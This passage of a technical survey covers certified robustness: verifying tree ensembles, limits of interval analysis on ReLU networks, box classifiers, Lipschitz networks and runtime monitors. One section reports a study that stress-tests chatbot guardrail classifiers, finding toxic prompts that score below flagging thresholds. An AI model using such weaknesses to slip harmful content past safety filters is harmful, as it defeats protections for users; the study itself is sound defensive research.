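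Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, point out that this merging usually stalls after a few steps because each step is exponentially harder than the last. Their algorithm, Veritas, instead extends the most promising combination of leaves by one leaf at a time. It keeps upper and lower bounds on the ensemble's highest possible output, and it supplies an input that reaches the lower bound. In their experiments, Veritas found exact answers more often than earlier methods and was orders of magnitude faster.

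These improvements do not remove the exponential growth. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size, and that random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees. Similar tools can check other properties. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses a general-purpose logic solver to test whether models of earthquake-related ground movement obey physical rules. It also mentions a sensitivity-checking method that handles ensembles of 800 trees.

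### Keeping thresholds apart

Another approach is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble "large-spread" for radius r if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2r apart. A feature can move only within an interval of length 2r, so it can cross thresholds in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore never interfere with each other.

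Suppose three trees decide by majority, all three classify an input correctly, and their robust radii at that input are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If the ensemble is large-spread for a radius above 0.5, its robust radius is 0.5, because that is the smallest radius at which two trees can be made to fail. In general, a verifier computes each tree's radius and sorts the radii, which takes O(N + m·log m) steps for an ensemble with N nodes and m trees.

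Ordinary forests rarely meet the condition, since their trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on the most useful features. In the datasets that Calzavara and colleagues tried, any two trees of an ordinary forest violated it. Finding the largest suitable subset of trees is NP-hard, so Calzavara and colleagues' training method selects trees greedily, and it shifts thresholds apart where necessary. For larger ensembles, it can also divide the features among groups of trees so that no two groups share a feature.

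The table compares standard and large-spread forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6, at the largest radius tested on each data set. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout the ball. A range means that the verifier for standard forests ran out of time on some inputs.

| Data set | Radius | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, standard | Robust, large-spread |
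|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (two classes) | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| MNIST (2s and 6s) | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The loss in accuracy ranges from zero to ten percentage points. On the malware data, the large-spread forest and a standard forest of 25 shallower trees both had an accuracy of 0.88. Robustness improved on all four data sets, though only slightly on Webspam.

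On the MNIST test set, the new verifier took 129 seconds and used 0.03 GB of memory for the large-spread forest. SILVA, an existing verifier, took 14,448 seconds and used 64 GB for the standard forest, and gave no answer for 190 inputs.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to boosted trees, whose leaves have numerical values. For an ℓ∞ ball, the verifier adds up the values of each tree's worst reachable leaf. This sum is the simple bound described above, but it is exact for a large-spread ensemble because a single input can reach all the worst leaves at once. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

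This result depends on the ℓ∞ norm. If the attacker has a total budget to divide among the features, choosing which trees to attack becomes a knapsack problem, and certification is NP-hard even for large-spread boosted ensembles. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a set of whole numbers add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the proof builds a one-split tree for each number, each on its own feature. Raising the feature for 5 from near 0 to just above 5 uses about 5 of the budget and adds 5 to the score. With a budget of 11, the attacker can reach a score of 11 only by finding the subset {3, 8}. The paper's algorithm for such budgets is still fast when the distances are small whole numbers.

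During training, the boosted version excludes any threshold that is too close to one in an earlier tree. For ℓ∞ balls, its accuracy matched that of ordinary boosted trees to two decimal places on all three data sets (0.97 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.99 on MNIST and Webspam). For other norms, it was at most 0.03 lower. Verifying 500 Fashion-MNIST images at the largest radius took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for SILVA on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On MNIST, SILVA verified ordinary ensembles just as fast or faster.

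These experiments used two-class problems with 254 to 784 features, enough to make it easy to keep thresholds apart. The condition becomes restrictive with fewer features and larger radii. If the features range from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.1, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can use any one feature. Users also have to choose the radius before training, because fast verification is not guaranteed for larger balls.

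The same condition would make a union of boxes easier to certify. Suppose that limits on the same feature in different boxes are always more than 2r apart, and that no box contains the whole ball of radius r around an input. The ball then extends beyond at least one limit of every box it meets, and for different boxes these limits are on different features. A single input in the ball can therefore violate all of them and be negative. So for radii up to r, a ball is safe only if one box contains it, and the score g is enough to check this. Boxes A and B do not meet the condition, because they share the limit x₁ = 2. A training method that enforces the condition would have to leave gaps between neighbouring boxes or merge them, and neither of the two papers on large-spread ensembles tests how much this would reduce accuracy for a union of boxes.

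## Why interval analysis fails on ReLU networks and when boxes avoid it

Interval analysis, also called interval bound propagation, is one of the least computationally demanding ways to certify a neural network. It replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit, so it can pass a ball of inputs through with little more computation than an ordinary evaluation. The limits are always valid, but they can be much too wide. For ReLU networks, some of this excess width is unavoidable whatever the weights. For a union of boxes in max–min form, interval analysis is exact for negative inputs, those outside the union. For positive inputs, its limits are too wide only when a ball needs several boxes to cover it.

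### Passing an interval through a network

Interval analysis adds [a, b] and [c, d] to get [a + c, b + d], negates [a, b] to get [−b, −a], and applies ReLU to each limit separately. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a weighted sum by its centre and width. The centre is computed from the input centres as usual, while the width is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Weights of opposite sign can therefore cancel in the centre but not in the width.

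The simplest example of the loss is x − x on [0, 1], which appears in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019). The true result is always 0, but the rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because they allow the two copies of x to take different values. If a formula uses each input only once, the rules are exact.

A small classifier shows the same effect. Suppose the inputs −2 and 2 are negative and 0 is positive, and the score is

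f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This equals 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1, so all three points have a robust radius of 1. No classifier can give all three a larger one, because neighbouring points are only 2 apart. For the ball of radius 0.6 around 0, interval analysis goes as follows:

1. The input x lies in [−0.6, 0.6], and so does −x.
2. Each ReLU unit outputs a value in [0, 0.6].
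3. The score lies in 1 − [0, 0.6] − [0, 0.6] = [−0.2, 1].

The true range is [0.4, 1], so the ball is safe, but the lower limit of −0.2 does not prove it. The output could reach that limit only if both units output 0.6, which would require x to be 0.6 and −0.6 at once. For a ball of radius r, the lower limit is 1 − 2r, so interval analysis certifies the point 0 only for radii below 0.5. Around 2 and −2, one of the units stays at 0 and the limits are exact.

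The loss of precision depends on how the network computes the function. The formula x + 1 − ReLU(2x) also equals 1 − |x|, but interval analysis gives it a lower bound of 1 − 3r on [−r, r], which certifies only radii below ⅓.

### Networks with tight bounds exist

Some networks give tighter interval bounds than others for the same function. Baader and colleagues prove that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

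The proof builds the network from "local bumps", functions that equal 1 on a box and drop steeply to 0 outside it. It cuts the function being approximated horizontally into thin slices, and for each slice it builds a smaller network that outputs 1 where the function is well above the slice and 0 where it is well below. This smaller network adds up local bumps and clips the total at 1, so it roughly represents a union of boxes.

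There are enough bumps that whenever the function is well above the slice throughout a ball, one of them equals 1 on the whole ball. The other bumps add between 0 and 1, so the total is at least 1. Clipping the total to exactly 1 removes the uncertainty from the overlapping bumps.

This is the same remedy as listing all the maximal boxes of a union, and it can take just as much computation. If a grid divides each feature into ten intervals, each feature has 55 possible ranges. That makes 3,025 possible boxes with two features and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ with ten.

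Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid. Their construction is also exponential, and they show that no efficient one exists under a standard complexity assumption. If a fast method could turn any network into a nearly equivalent one with tight interval bounds, a single interval pass would give the approximate range of the original network's output. But for outputs between 0 and 1, estimating that range to within any fixed error below ½ is harder than any NP-complete problem, provided that coNP is not contained in NP. So even someone who already has a robust network may be unable to find a version that intervals can certify.

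### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network of any size or depth lets interval analysis certify all three points −2, 0 and 2 for every radius below 1. Choosing a better formula therefore cannot avoid the loss on these points.

Suppose such a network existed. Its score would be positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1 and at 1. The paper's main theorem is that when a ReLU network has the same output at two different inputs, some interval strictly between them has interval bounds that include that output. So the bounds on the score include 0 for some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1. Some ball around 0 with a radius below 1 contains [a, b], so its bounds also include 0, and interval analysis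 cannot certify it. In the network above, interval analysis already gives a lower bound of 0 on the score for [−½, ½].

This does not contradict the positive theorems, because they allow a small error. For example, the score can be the sum of two ramps minus 1.5, where one ramp rises from 0 at x = −1.1 to 1 at x = −0.9 and the other falls from 1 at x = 0.9 to 0 at x = 1.1. Two layers of ReLU units can compute each ramp. The rising one is 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(5x + 5.5)), and interval analysis computes its range exactly because x appears only once.

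On the ball of radius 0.9 around 0, both ramps equal 1 and the score is 0.5. Interval analysis certifies this point for all radii below 0.95, and the other two for all radii below 1. Making the ramps ten times as steep raises the 0.95 limit to 0.995. Even steeper ramps bring the limit closer to 1 but never to 1. The positive theorems provide a suitable network for each tolerance, while the impossibility theorem concerns a single network with no tolerance. As the radius approaches 1, the lowest true score in the ball approaches 0, so any fixed error in the bounds is eventually too large.

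Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the large gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. At the time, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem can explain very little of this gap, since a network with a few units gets within half a per cent of the full radius. The difficulty of finding good networks is a more plausible cause.

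### One hidden layer

A second theorem in the same paper is more restrictive and concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels. For any α up to 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer lets interval analysis certify radius α at every one of ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 such points. For these networks, interval analysis therefore cannot certify a radius of 0.5 at all of nine points, or a radius of 0.1 at all of 25. One hidden layer is enough to give every point its full robust radius if interval analysis does not have to prove it.

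In the zigzag used earlier for parity, ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …, each new term's weight cancels the slope left by the earlier terms, but interval analysis still adds up the widths of all the terms' intervals. With a threshold of ½, every whole number has a robust radius of ½. At s = 3, where the score is 1, four terms vary within a ball of radius r, with absolute weights 1, 2, 2 and 2. The lower bound on the score is therefore 1 − 7r, which certifies only radii below 1/14. At s = 21, in a longer zigzag, the bound is 1 − 43r and certifies only radii below 1/86. Adding units that are active to the left of their turning point can slow this growth, but the theorem shows that it cannot prevent it.

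A second hidden layer removes the limit. Clipped ramps are constant on every ball of radius 0.9, so a network can add as many as it needs without loss.

### Tighter bounds on each unit

Verification tools often use tighter bounds than intervals. The triangle relaxation bounds a unit's output in terms of its input. If z lies between −r and r, then ReLU(z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most (z + r)/2, and these three lines form a triangle around the graph of the function. In the score 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the two units have upper bounds (x + r)/2 and (−x + r)/2. Adding these cancels x, so the units sum to at most r and the score is at least 1 − r, which is its exact minimum.

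Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show the limits of this improvement. With one input feature, every monotone continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a ReLU network for which interval analysis is exact. The triangle relaxation allows this for convex continuous piecewise linear functions too, such as |x|. The paper proves that this fails with two features, because no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact bounds under any method that relaxes one unit at a time. For example, the usual network, y + ReLU(x − y), has a true maximum of 1 on the unit square, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 and interval analysis gives 2.

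Considering several units together helps but does not solve the general problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove a "universal convex barrier". Their simplest example is a network whose first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the first layer can produce but 0 at (1, 1). Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), so a method that describes each layer's possible outputs by a convex set gets a lower bound of at most 0, although the true minimum is 1.

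The barrier remains even if the method jointly analyses any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, and the error can be arbitrarily large. It also holds for other activation functions, such as tanh.

Mao and colleagues give two ways around this limitation. The first adds ReLU units that carry a copy of the input to the last layer, without changing the function the network computes. The best possible layer-by-layer relaxation is then exact, although computing it may be intractable. The second splits the input set into convex pieces that stay convex through every layer, and bounds the network's output on each piece separately.

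Splitting the input region never makes plain interval analysis exact for the ReLU version of the maximum. However finely a verifier divides the unit square, one piece contains the corner (1, 1). If that piece starts at 0.99 in both features, interval analysis gives an upper limit of 1.01 instead of 1. The error shrinks as the pieces get smaller, so splitting can still prove any bound that is looser than the exact one.

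### The same three points with a box

The positive region in the three-point example is the box [−1, 1], whose max–min score is min(x + 1, 1 − x). This is again 1 − |x|, but a verifier can treat the minimum as a single operation. The minimum of a value in [a, b] and a value in [c, d] lies between min(a, c) and min(b, d).

Around 0, both slacks lie in [1 − r, 1 + r], so the score does too. The upper limit exceeds the true maximum of 1, but the lower limit is exact and certifies every radius below 1. Around 2, the slack 1 − x lies in [−1 − r, −1 + r] and the other slack is larger, so the bounds are exact. Interval analysis gives the correct sign for every interval entirely inside (−1, 1) or entirely outside [−1, 1].

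The table gives the limit on the radii that interval analysis can certify with each formula. The true value is 1 throughout.

| Score | At −2 | At 0 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 − ReLU(2x) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two clipped ramps | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| min(x + 1, 1 − x), with min as one operation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Writing the minimum in the last row as a − ReLU(a − b), with a = x + 1 and b = 1 − x, gives the first row. Exporting a box classifier to a verification tool as a ReLU network can therefore lose certificates that the original form would have given. The impossibility theorem shows that no other ReLU version would avoid the loss completely.

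The theorem covers only networks whose activation functions take one number at a time and are monotonic, so it does not apply to the last row. Mirman and colleagues note that it also does not cover the absolute value, and interval analysis is exact for 1 − |x| if |x| is a single operation. A suitable operation removes an obstacle in principle, but training still has to find good weights. In Mirman and colleagues' preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with functions like the absolute value made networks neither easier to train nor easier to certify.

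### Intervals on a union of boxes

The same rules apply with several features and boxes, where the score g takes the smallest slack in each box and then the largest of these values across boxes. Each slack uses one feature once, so within a ball of radius r around x, its range extends exactly r above and below its value at x. Taking minima and maxima preserves this, so interval analysis gives the range [g(x) − r, g(x) + r] for the score. It certifies a positive input up to radius g(x) and a negative one for every radius below −g(x). One evaluation of the score therefore gives the certified radius without a separate interval pass.

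As the previous section showed, this radius is exact for negative inputs but can be too small for positive ones, such as (1.9, 1) in the running example. Every input in the ball of radius 0.5 around that point is positive, but interval analysis gives lower limits of −0.4 for box A and −0.6 for box B, and therefore −0.4 for their union. The two minima occur at different inputs, on opposite sides of the shared face, but the rule for the maximum combines them as if they could occur at the same input.

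Splitting the ball at x₁ = 2 solves this, since the left piece lies in A and the right piece in B. For a union of boxes, a finite number of splits is always enough, because after a cut at every box limit that crosses the ball, each piece lies in a single box or contains negative inputs. For the ReLU version of the maximum, no finite number of splits makes the bounds exact. Even with boxes, though, one cut in each of 20 features makes more than a million pieces. Checking coverage is also hard, so no shortcut is always fast unless P = NP.

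This success comes partly from the minimum and partly from the axis-aligned faces. A minimum of slanted linear functions also has exact lower limits, so interval analysis can tell exactly whether a ball lies inside a convex region with slanted sides, but it can fail to show that a ball lies outside one. For example, the wedge where x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁ points upwards with its tip at (0, 0), and the ball of radius 0.4 around (0, 0.5) lies entirely above it. Some inputs in the ball satisfy the first condition and others satisfy the second, so each slack has an upper limit of 0.3 and interval analysis cannot rule out an overlap. Boxes avoid this failure because a ball that misses a box lies entirely beyond one of its faces.

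Soft boxes lose much of this advantage. HyperNN's smooth maximum uses each box's score several times, in both the numerator and the denominator. With only one box, the smooth maximum equals that box's score, but for a score in [0.7, 0.8] and φ = 0.1, interval analysis gives about [0.26, 2.17]. Hardening the model before certifying it avoids this problem as well.

Unions of boxes also have no equivalent of the three-point theorem. For any finite data set without conflicting labels, let 2δ be the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a positive and a negative example. Center a cube with sides of 2δ on each positive example. Every positive example then has a certified radius of at least δ, and interval analysis certifies every negative example for all radii below δ. This works for any number of alternating points, but it needs one box per positive example.

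### Maxima, minima and Lipschitz networks

A function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if changing every feature by at most r changes the output by at most r. The score g has this property, which also explains why its size is a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a family of neural networks designed to have this property. If every class score is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, half the gap between the two highest scores is a certified radius, which takes one evaluation to compute.

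The usual way to build such a network is to limit the weights so that the absolute weights going into each unit add up to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) shows that this works badly for logical rules. For example, to compute an OR of d yes-or-no features, a network with limited weights can average them, but the average is 0 when all features are 0 and only 1/d when one of them is 1. A threshold halfway between these values gives a certified radius of 1/(2d). The maximum of the features would rise from 0 to 1, which gives a radius of ½.

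Zhang and colleagues prove that standard Lipschitz networks can do essentially no better than averaging. For OR, AND, parity, majority and every other non-constant rule that depends only on the number of 1s, there is a data set on which no such network can exceed a radius of 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for d = 784 pixels. The limit holds for any activation function that takes one number at a time, including the absolute value. These networks also cannot approximate order statistics, such as the largest, smallest or middle feature value. On the unit cube, their error is at least ½ − 1/(2d) at some input, so for large d they can do little better than always answering ½, which is never off by more than ½.

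The ℓ∞-distance network avoids this limit with a different kind of unit, which outputs

max over i of |x_i − w_i|, plus a constant b.

This is the ℓ∞ distance from the input to a centre w. With b = −r, the output is at most 0 exactly when the input lies in the cube with centre w and sides of 2r, so each unit is a box neuron for a cube, with the sign of its output reversed. If the features are bounded, a second layer can output the negative of the smallest of these values, which is the max–min score for a union of cubes. A unit can also output the largest feature value, if w_i = −c for every feature and b = −c, with c large enough.

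Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of such units can represent any function of yes-or-no features, because any such function can be written as a DNF. The theorem does not limit the number of units, and some functions, such as parity, need exponentially long DNFs. In deeper networks of this kind, the decision regions are no longer unions of boxes in the original features, because later layers compute distances between the outputs of earlier ones.

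### Certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's prediction is both correct and certified at a given radius. On CIFAR-10, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255, on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

The leading methods at the smaller radius, 2/255, use intervals to train ReLU networks. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), adds two penalties. The first grows as the network's outputs on attacked images differ more from a more robust teacher network's outputs on the originals. The second is an interval bound on the worst loss within the ball. AD-CERT's certified accuracy at this radius is 65.08%, compared with 64.60% for CC-Dist, a similar method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

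In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the best result at 8/255, with 40.39% against 35.84% for AD-CERT and 35.28% for interval training alone. SortNet generalises the ℓ∞-distance network by sorting each unit's inputs and taking a weighted sum of the sorted values. At 2/255 it reaches only 56.94%, so neither approach is best at both radii.

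Progress has been slow. In 2019, Baader and colleagues gave 32.04% as the best certified accuracy at 8/255, about eight points below SortNet. Larger image collections are much harder. Zhang and colleagues reported 18.18% on TinyImageNet and 9.54% on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images. On MNIST, AD-CERT reaches 93.98% at a radius of 0.3.

Interval bounds are useful in training even though they are so loose. Melis and colleagues point to earlier work which found that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. Training with intervals also changes the weights so that the interval bounds become tighter. They can be much tighter than on ordinarily trained networks, but keeping them tight reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

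Accuracy under known attacks is higher than certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports a CIFAR-10 model, trained on 300 million generated images, that withstands known attacks on 74% of images, but nobody has certified that figure.

Software errors can also make certificates wrong. The same tutorial describes a check of the code for one Lipschitz method. The check found errors that let a model receive certificates on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on an even larger share of the test images. Certifying a hard box takes one subtraction for each limit and then only comparisons, so rounding errors can enter in far fewer places.

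## Boxes in the feature space of deep networks

Limits on single inputs make sense when each input is a quantity such as age or weight, but not when it is one pixel of a photograph. For images and text, researchers instead use a deep network to convert the input into learned features, which are the values of the units in one of its later layers, and define boxes over those features. A certificate for such a box applies to a region of feature space, and finding which inputs map into that region takes a further step.

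### Why boxes on pixels and text fail

If one two-pixel image has a white stroke on the left, (1, 0), and another has it on the right, (0, 1), the smallest box that contains both is [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also contains the blank image and the all-white one. The same happens when a handwritten digit moves sideways. A large box around many pictures of a 7 also contains many images that show nothing recognizable, while small boxes miss many new 7s. For example, the hyperblock model's 2,534 boxes covered only 70% of the test digits.

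According to Cheng (2020) in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, limits on pixel values cannot describe a set of images compactly. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) add in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that two images with similar pixel values may not show the same kind of object.

Text is harder still, because computers store it as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) with arbitrary identification numbers. A range of these numbers, such as 500 to 510, therefore has no meaning. Finding a meaningful neighbourhood of a text that computers can also handle efficiently is an open problem, according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026).

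### What a box on learned features looks like from the input

Let φ(x) be the list of features the network learns to compute from the input x. A box on these features accepts x when φ(x) lies in the box. The accepted inputs usually don't form a box in the input space. For example, if the only learned feature is x₁ + x₂, the limit "at most 1" accepts the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which no finite union of boxes on x₁ and x₂ can match exactly.

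For a ReLU network, the inputs accepted by a box in feature space form a union of polytopes. Yahiaoui and colleagues show that the box can break up into as many as 2ⁿ pieces at the input, where n is the number of monitored units whose limits lie on either side of zero. Ten such units can produce up to 1,024 pieces. The box is also no longer a simple rule about the inputs.

### From a radius in feature space to a radius at the input

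The Lipschitz constant L of a feature map φ is the smallest number such that changing each input value by at most s changes each learned feature by at most L·s. If a box contains every point within r of φ(x) in every coordinate, then changing each value of x by at most r/L keeps the learned features in that box.

For example, let φ(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and let the box be [0, 10]. Changing each coordinate of x by at most s changes the feature by at most 5s, so L = 5. The input (2, 1) has the feature value 4, which is 4 from the nearest limit, so its certified radius is 4/5 = 0.8. This radius is exact, because (1.2, 1.8) has the feature value 0, on the face of the box. If the weights were 100 times larger and the feature were still 4 from its nearest limit, the radius would be only 0.008. A radius in feature space therefore guarantees a specific radius at the input only if L, or an upper bound on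 it, is known.

We can compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant by adding up the absolute weights going into each unit, taking the largest total in each layer, and multiplying these totals across layers. ReLU never increases a difference, so it doesn't raise the bound. But the product grows quickly with depth. Ten layers with a largest total of 3 each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so a radius of 1 in feature space guarantees a radius of only about 0.00002 at the input, far less than one step on the usual 256-level colour scale (about 0.004). The true radius may be far larger, since one input change rarely has the worst possible effect in every layer. The Lipschitz networks in the previous section avoid this problem because their constant is at most 1, so the radius carries over unchanged.

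A counterexample found in feature space may not correspond to any input. Suppose a network computes the two features (x, x) from a single input x. All its outputs lie on a diagonal line, so no input produces the point (0, 1), but a verifier that searches the whole feature space may still report this point as a counterexample.

### Testing guardrails with boxes

Kezins and colleagues applied boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen the messages to and from a chatbot for harmful content. Developers usually evaluate these classifiers by red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful messages past them, but red-teaming, like other testing, cannot provide a certificate.

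The researchers trained three guardrail classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each one, the language model turns a prompt into learned features x₁, …, x_d, and a final unit computes the score σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b), where σ is the sigmoid. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each model and drew a box around the prompts' learned features. The box specifies a region of harm but does not itself classify prompts. The researchers then checked whether the classifier flags every point in the box.

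The check has a simple formula. The sigmoid rises with its input, so the score is lowest in the box where the weighted sum is lowest. Each feature contributes to the sum separately, as in a vote among one-feature rules, so this worst-case point has every positively weighted feature at its lower limit and every negatively weighted feature at its upper limit.

Suppose the box is [1, 3] × [0, 2], the weights are 2 and −1, and b = 0.5. The worst-case point is (1, 2), where the sum is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the score is 0.62. This is above the threshold of 0.48, so the classifier flags the whole box. If the first lower limit were 0 instead of 1, the worst-case point would be (0, 2), which is a counterexample because its score is 0.18.

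Certifying a box in feature space takes only interval analysis of a single weighted sum. The analysis is exact because each feature appears once, and it takes time proportional to the number of features. It is this easy because it covers only the final unit and leaves out the language model. A successful certificate would apply to every prompt whose learned features land in the box, however it is worded, but would not show which prompts those are.

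Before drawing the boxes, Kezins and colleagues also rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the toxic prompts vary most, which makes the boxes tighter. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the check remains exact. But each limit then applies to a mixture of the original learned features, so the boxes are not aligned with the axes of the original feature space.

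The researchers tried one box around all the prompts for each model, and several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts, each with two thresholds. Every configuration contained a counterexample. For the single boxes, this follows from the data. The lowest scores among the 10,000 toxic prompts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, each below both of that model's thresholds, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across the models. The single boxes contain these failures, and running the classifiers on the prompts would have revealed them. The result follows less directly for the smaller boxes, because the clustering method can leave out prompts that fit no cluster.

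The worst-case points may not correspond to any real prompt. Each is a corner of the box, where every feature takes an extreme value, and Kezins and colleagues have no way of turning these points back into text. The low-scoring toxic prompts are therefore better evidence of a practical weakness than the worst-case points.

Even a successful certificate would have covered only some toxic prompts. The researchers built the boxes from 9,900 toxic prompts and tested them on 100 others. Llama's single box had a recall of 23%, meaning it contained 23 of the 100, although the classifier flagged all 100 toxic prompts in its own test. Using several smaller boxes raised the recall to at most 28%, while precision fell from 89% to about 64%. GPT-2's single box had a recall of 83% but a precision of only 56%, so it also contained many harmless prompts. Llama has many more learned features than the other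 two models, and boxes fit scattered points poorly in high dimensions.

Kezins and colleagues also modelled the toxic prompts as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier flags. The shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the thresholds that best balanced missed prompts and false alarms. These figures apply to the fitted distributions, so their reliability depends on how well those distributions match the prompts.

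### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a picture of a lorry as a cat or a dog. A monitor is a separate check that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built a monitor from boxes in the space of learned features. For each class, their method collects the features of the correctly classified training examples, groups them into clusters and draws the smallest box around each cluster, so each class has its own union-of-boxes classifier. The monitor accepts the network's answer if the input's features lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class, and otherwise raises an alarm.

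The method relies on the later layers giving similar features to inputs of the same class and different features to inputs of different classes. An input whose features lie outside all the boxes cannot have been among the examples used to build them, but one whose features lie inside a box may still be of an unknown kind.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on digits, clothing, small colour photographs and German traffic signs, training each network on some of the classes and using the rest as unfamiliar inputs. Checking an image took less than a millisecond. On digits with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms, but larger boxes also accepted more unfamiliar images. They also tried octagons, which add slanted limits on pairs of features. Boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false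 alarms, and took 2 seconds rather than 121.

Empty space inside the boxes is a common cause of missed detections. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) illustrates this with five points in the unit square, three towards the upper left and two towards the lower right. One box around all five has an area of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Separate boxes around the two groups measure 0.1 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.1, for a total area of 0.09, an eighth of the large box. A monitor with the single box would also accept any input whose features fell in the other seven eighths, which contain no examples.

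Wu and colleagues monitored a network trained on digits while it processed a mix of 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 images of clothing. The monitors raised very few false alarms but missed many of the clothing images because the boxes were too coarse. Using more and smaller clusters improved detection for most digits. At the extreme, where each box contains a single example, the monitor rejects nearly every new input. The researchers also drew boxes around misclassified training examples, so that the monitor could output "uncertain" when an input fell in both kinds of box.

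### Monitors with a guarantee at the input

Cheng tested a monitor on a network that steered a vehicle around a laboratory race track using camera images, and found that small changes in lighting caused too many false alarms. He then surrounded each training image with an ℓ∞ ball, passed the ball through the network by interval analysis, and drew the monitor's box around all the resulting intervals. This monitor provably raises no alarm for any input within the chosen radius of a training image.

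This guarantee holds at the input without a separate calculation of L. Loose interval bounds preserve it because they only enlarge the box, though a larger box may miss more unfamiliar inputs. On the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection of darkness, a construction site and ice stayed about the same. The guarantee covers only the alarm, so the network's answer may still be wrong when the monitor raises no alarm.

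A monitor can also make verification easier. An engineer can prove a property of the network's last few layers for every point in the box, and the monitor then checks that the features stay in the box while the network runs. Cheng reports that researchers have applied this approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to autonomous driving on highways. The resulting guarantee covers only inputs for which the monitor raises no alarm.

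### From a yes-or-no test to a score

A hard box does not measure how unusual an input is, so users cannot trade off false alarms against missed detections by adjusting a single threshold. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) compared 19 other monitors by area under the ROC curve, but had to leave out the box monitor for this reason. Results also depended heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. GradNorm, for example, had the highest area for images with added noise, 0.89, but an area of 0 for images with inverted colours.

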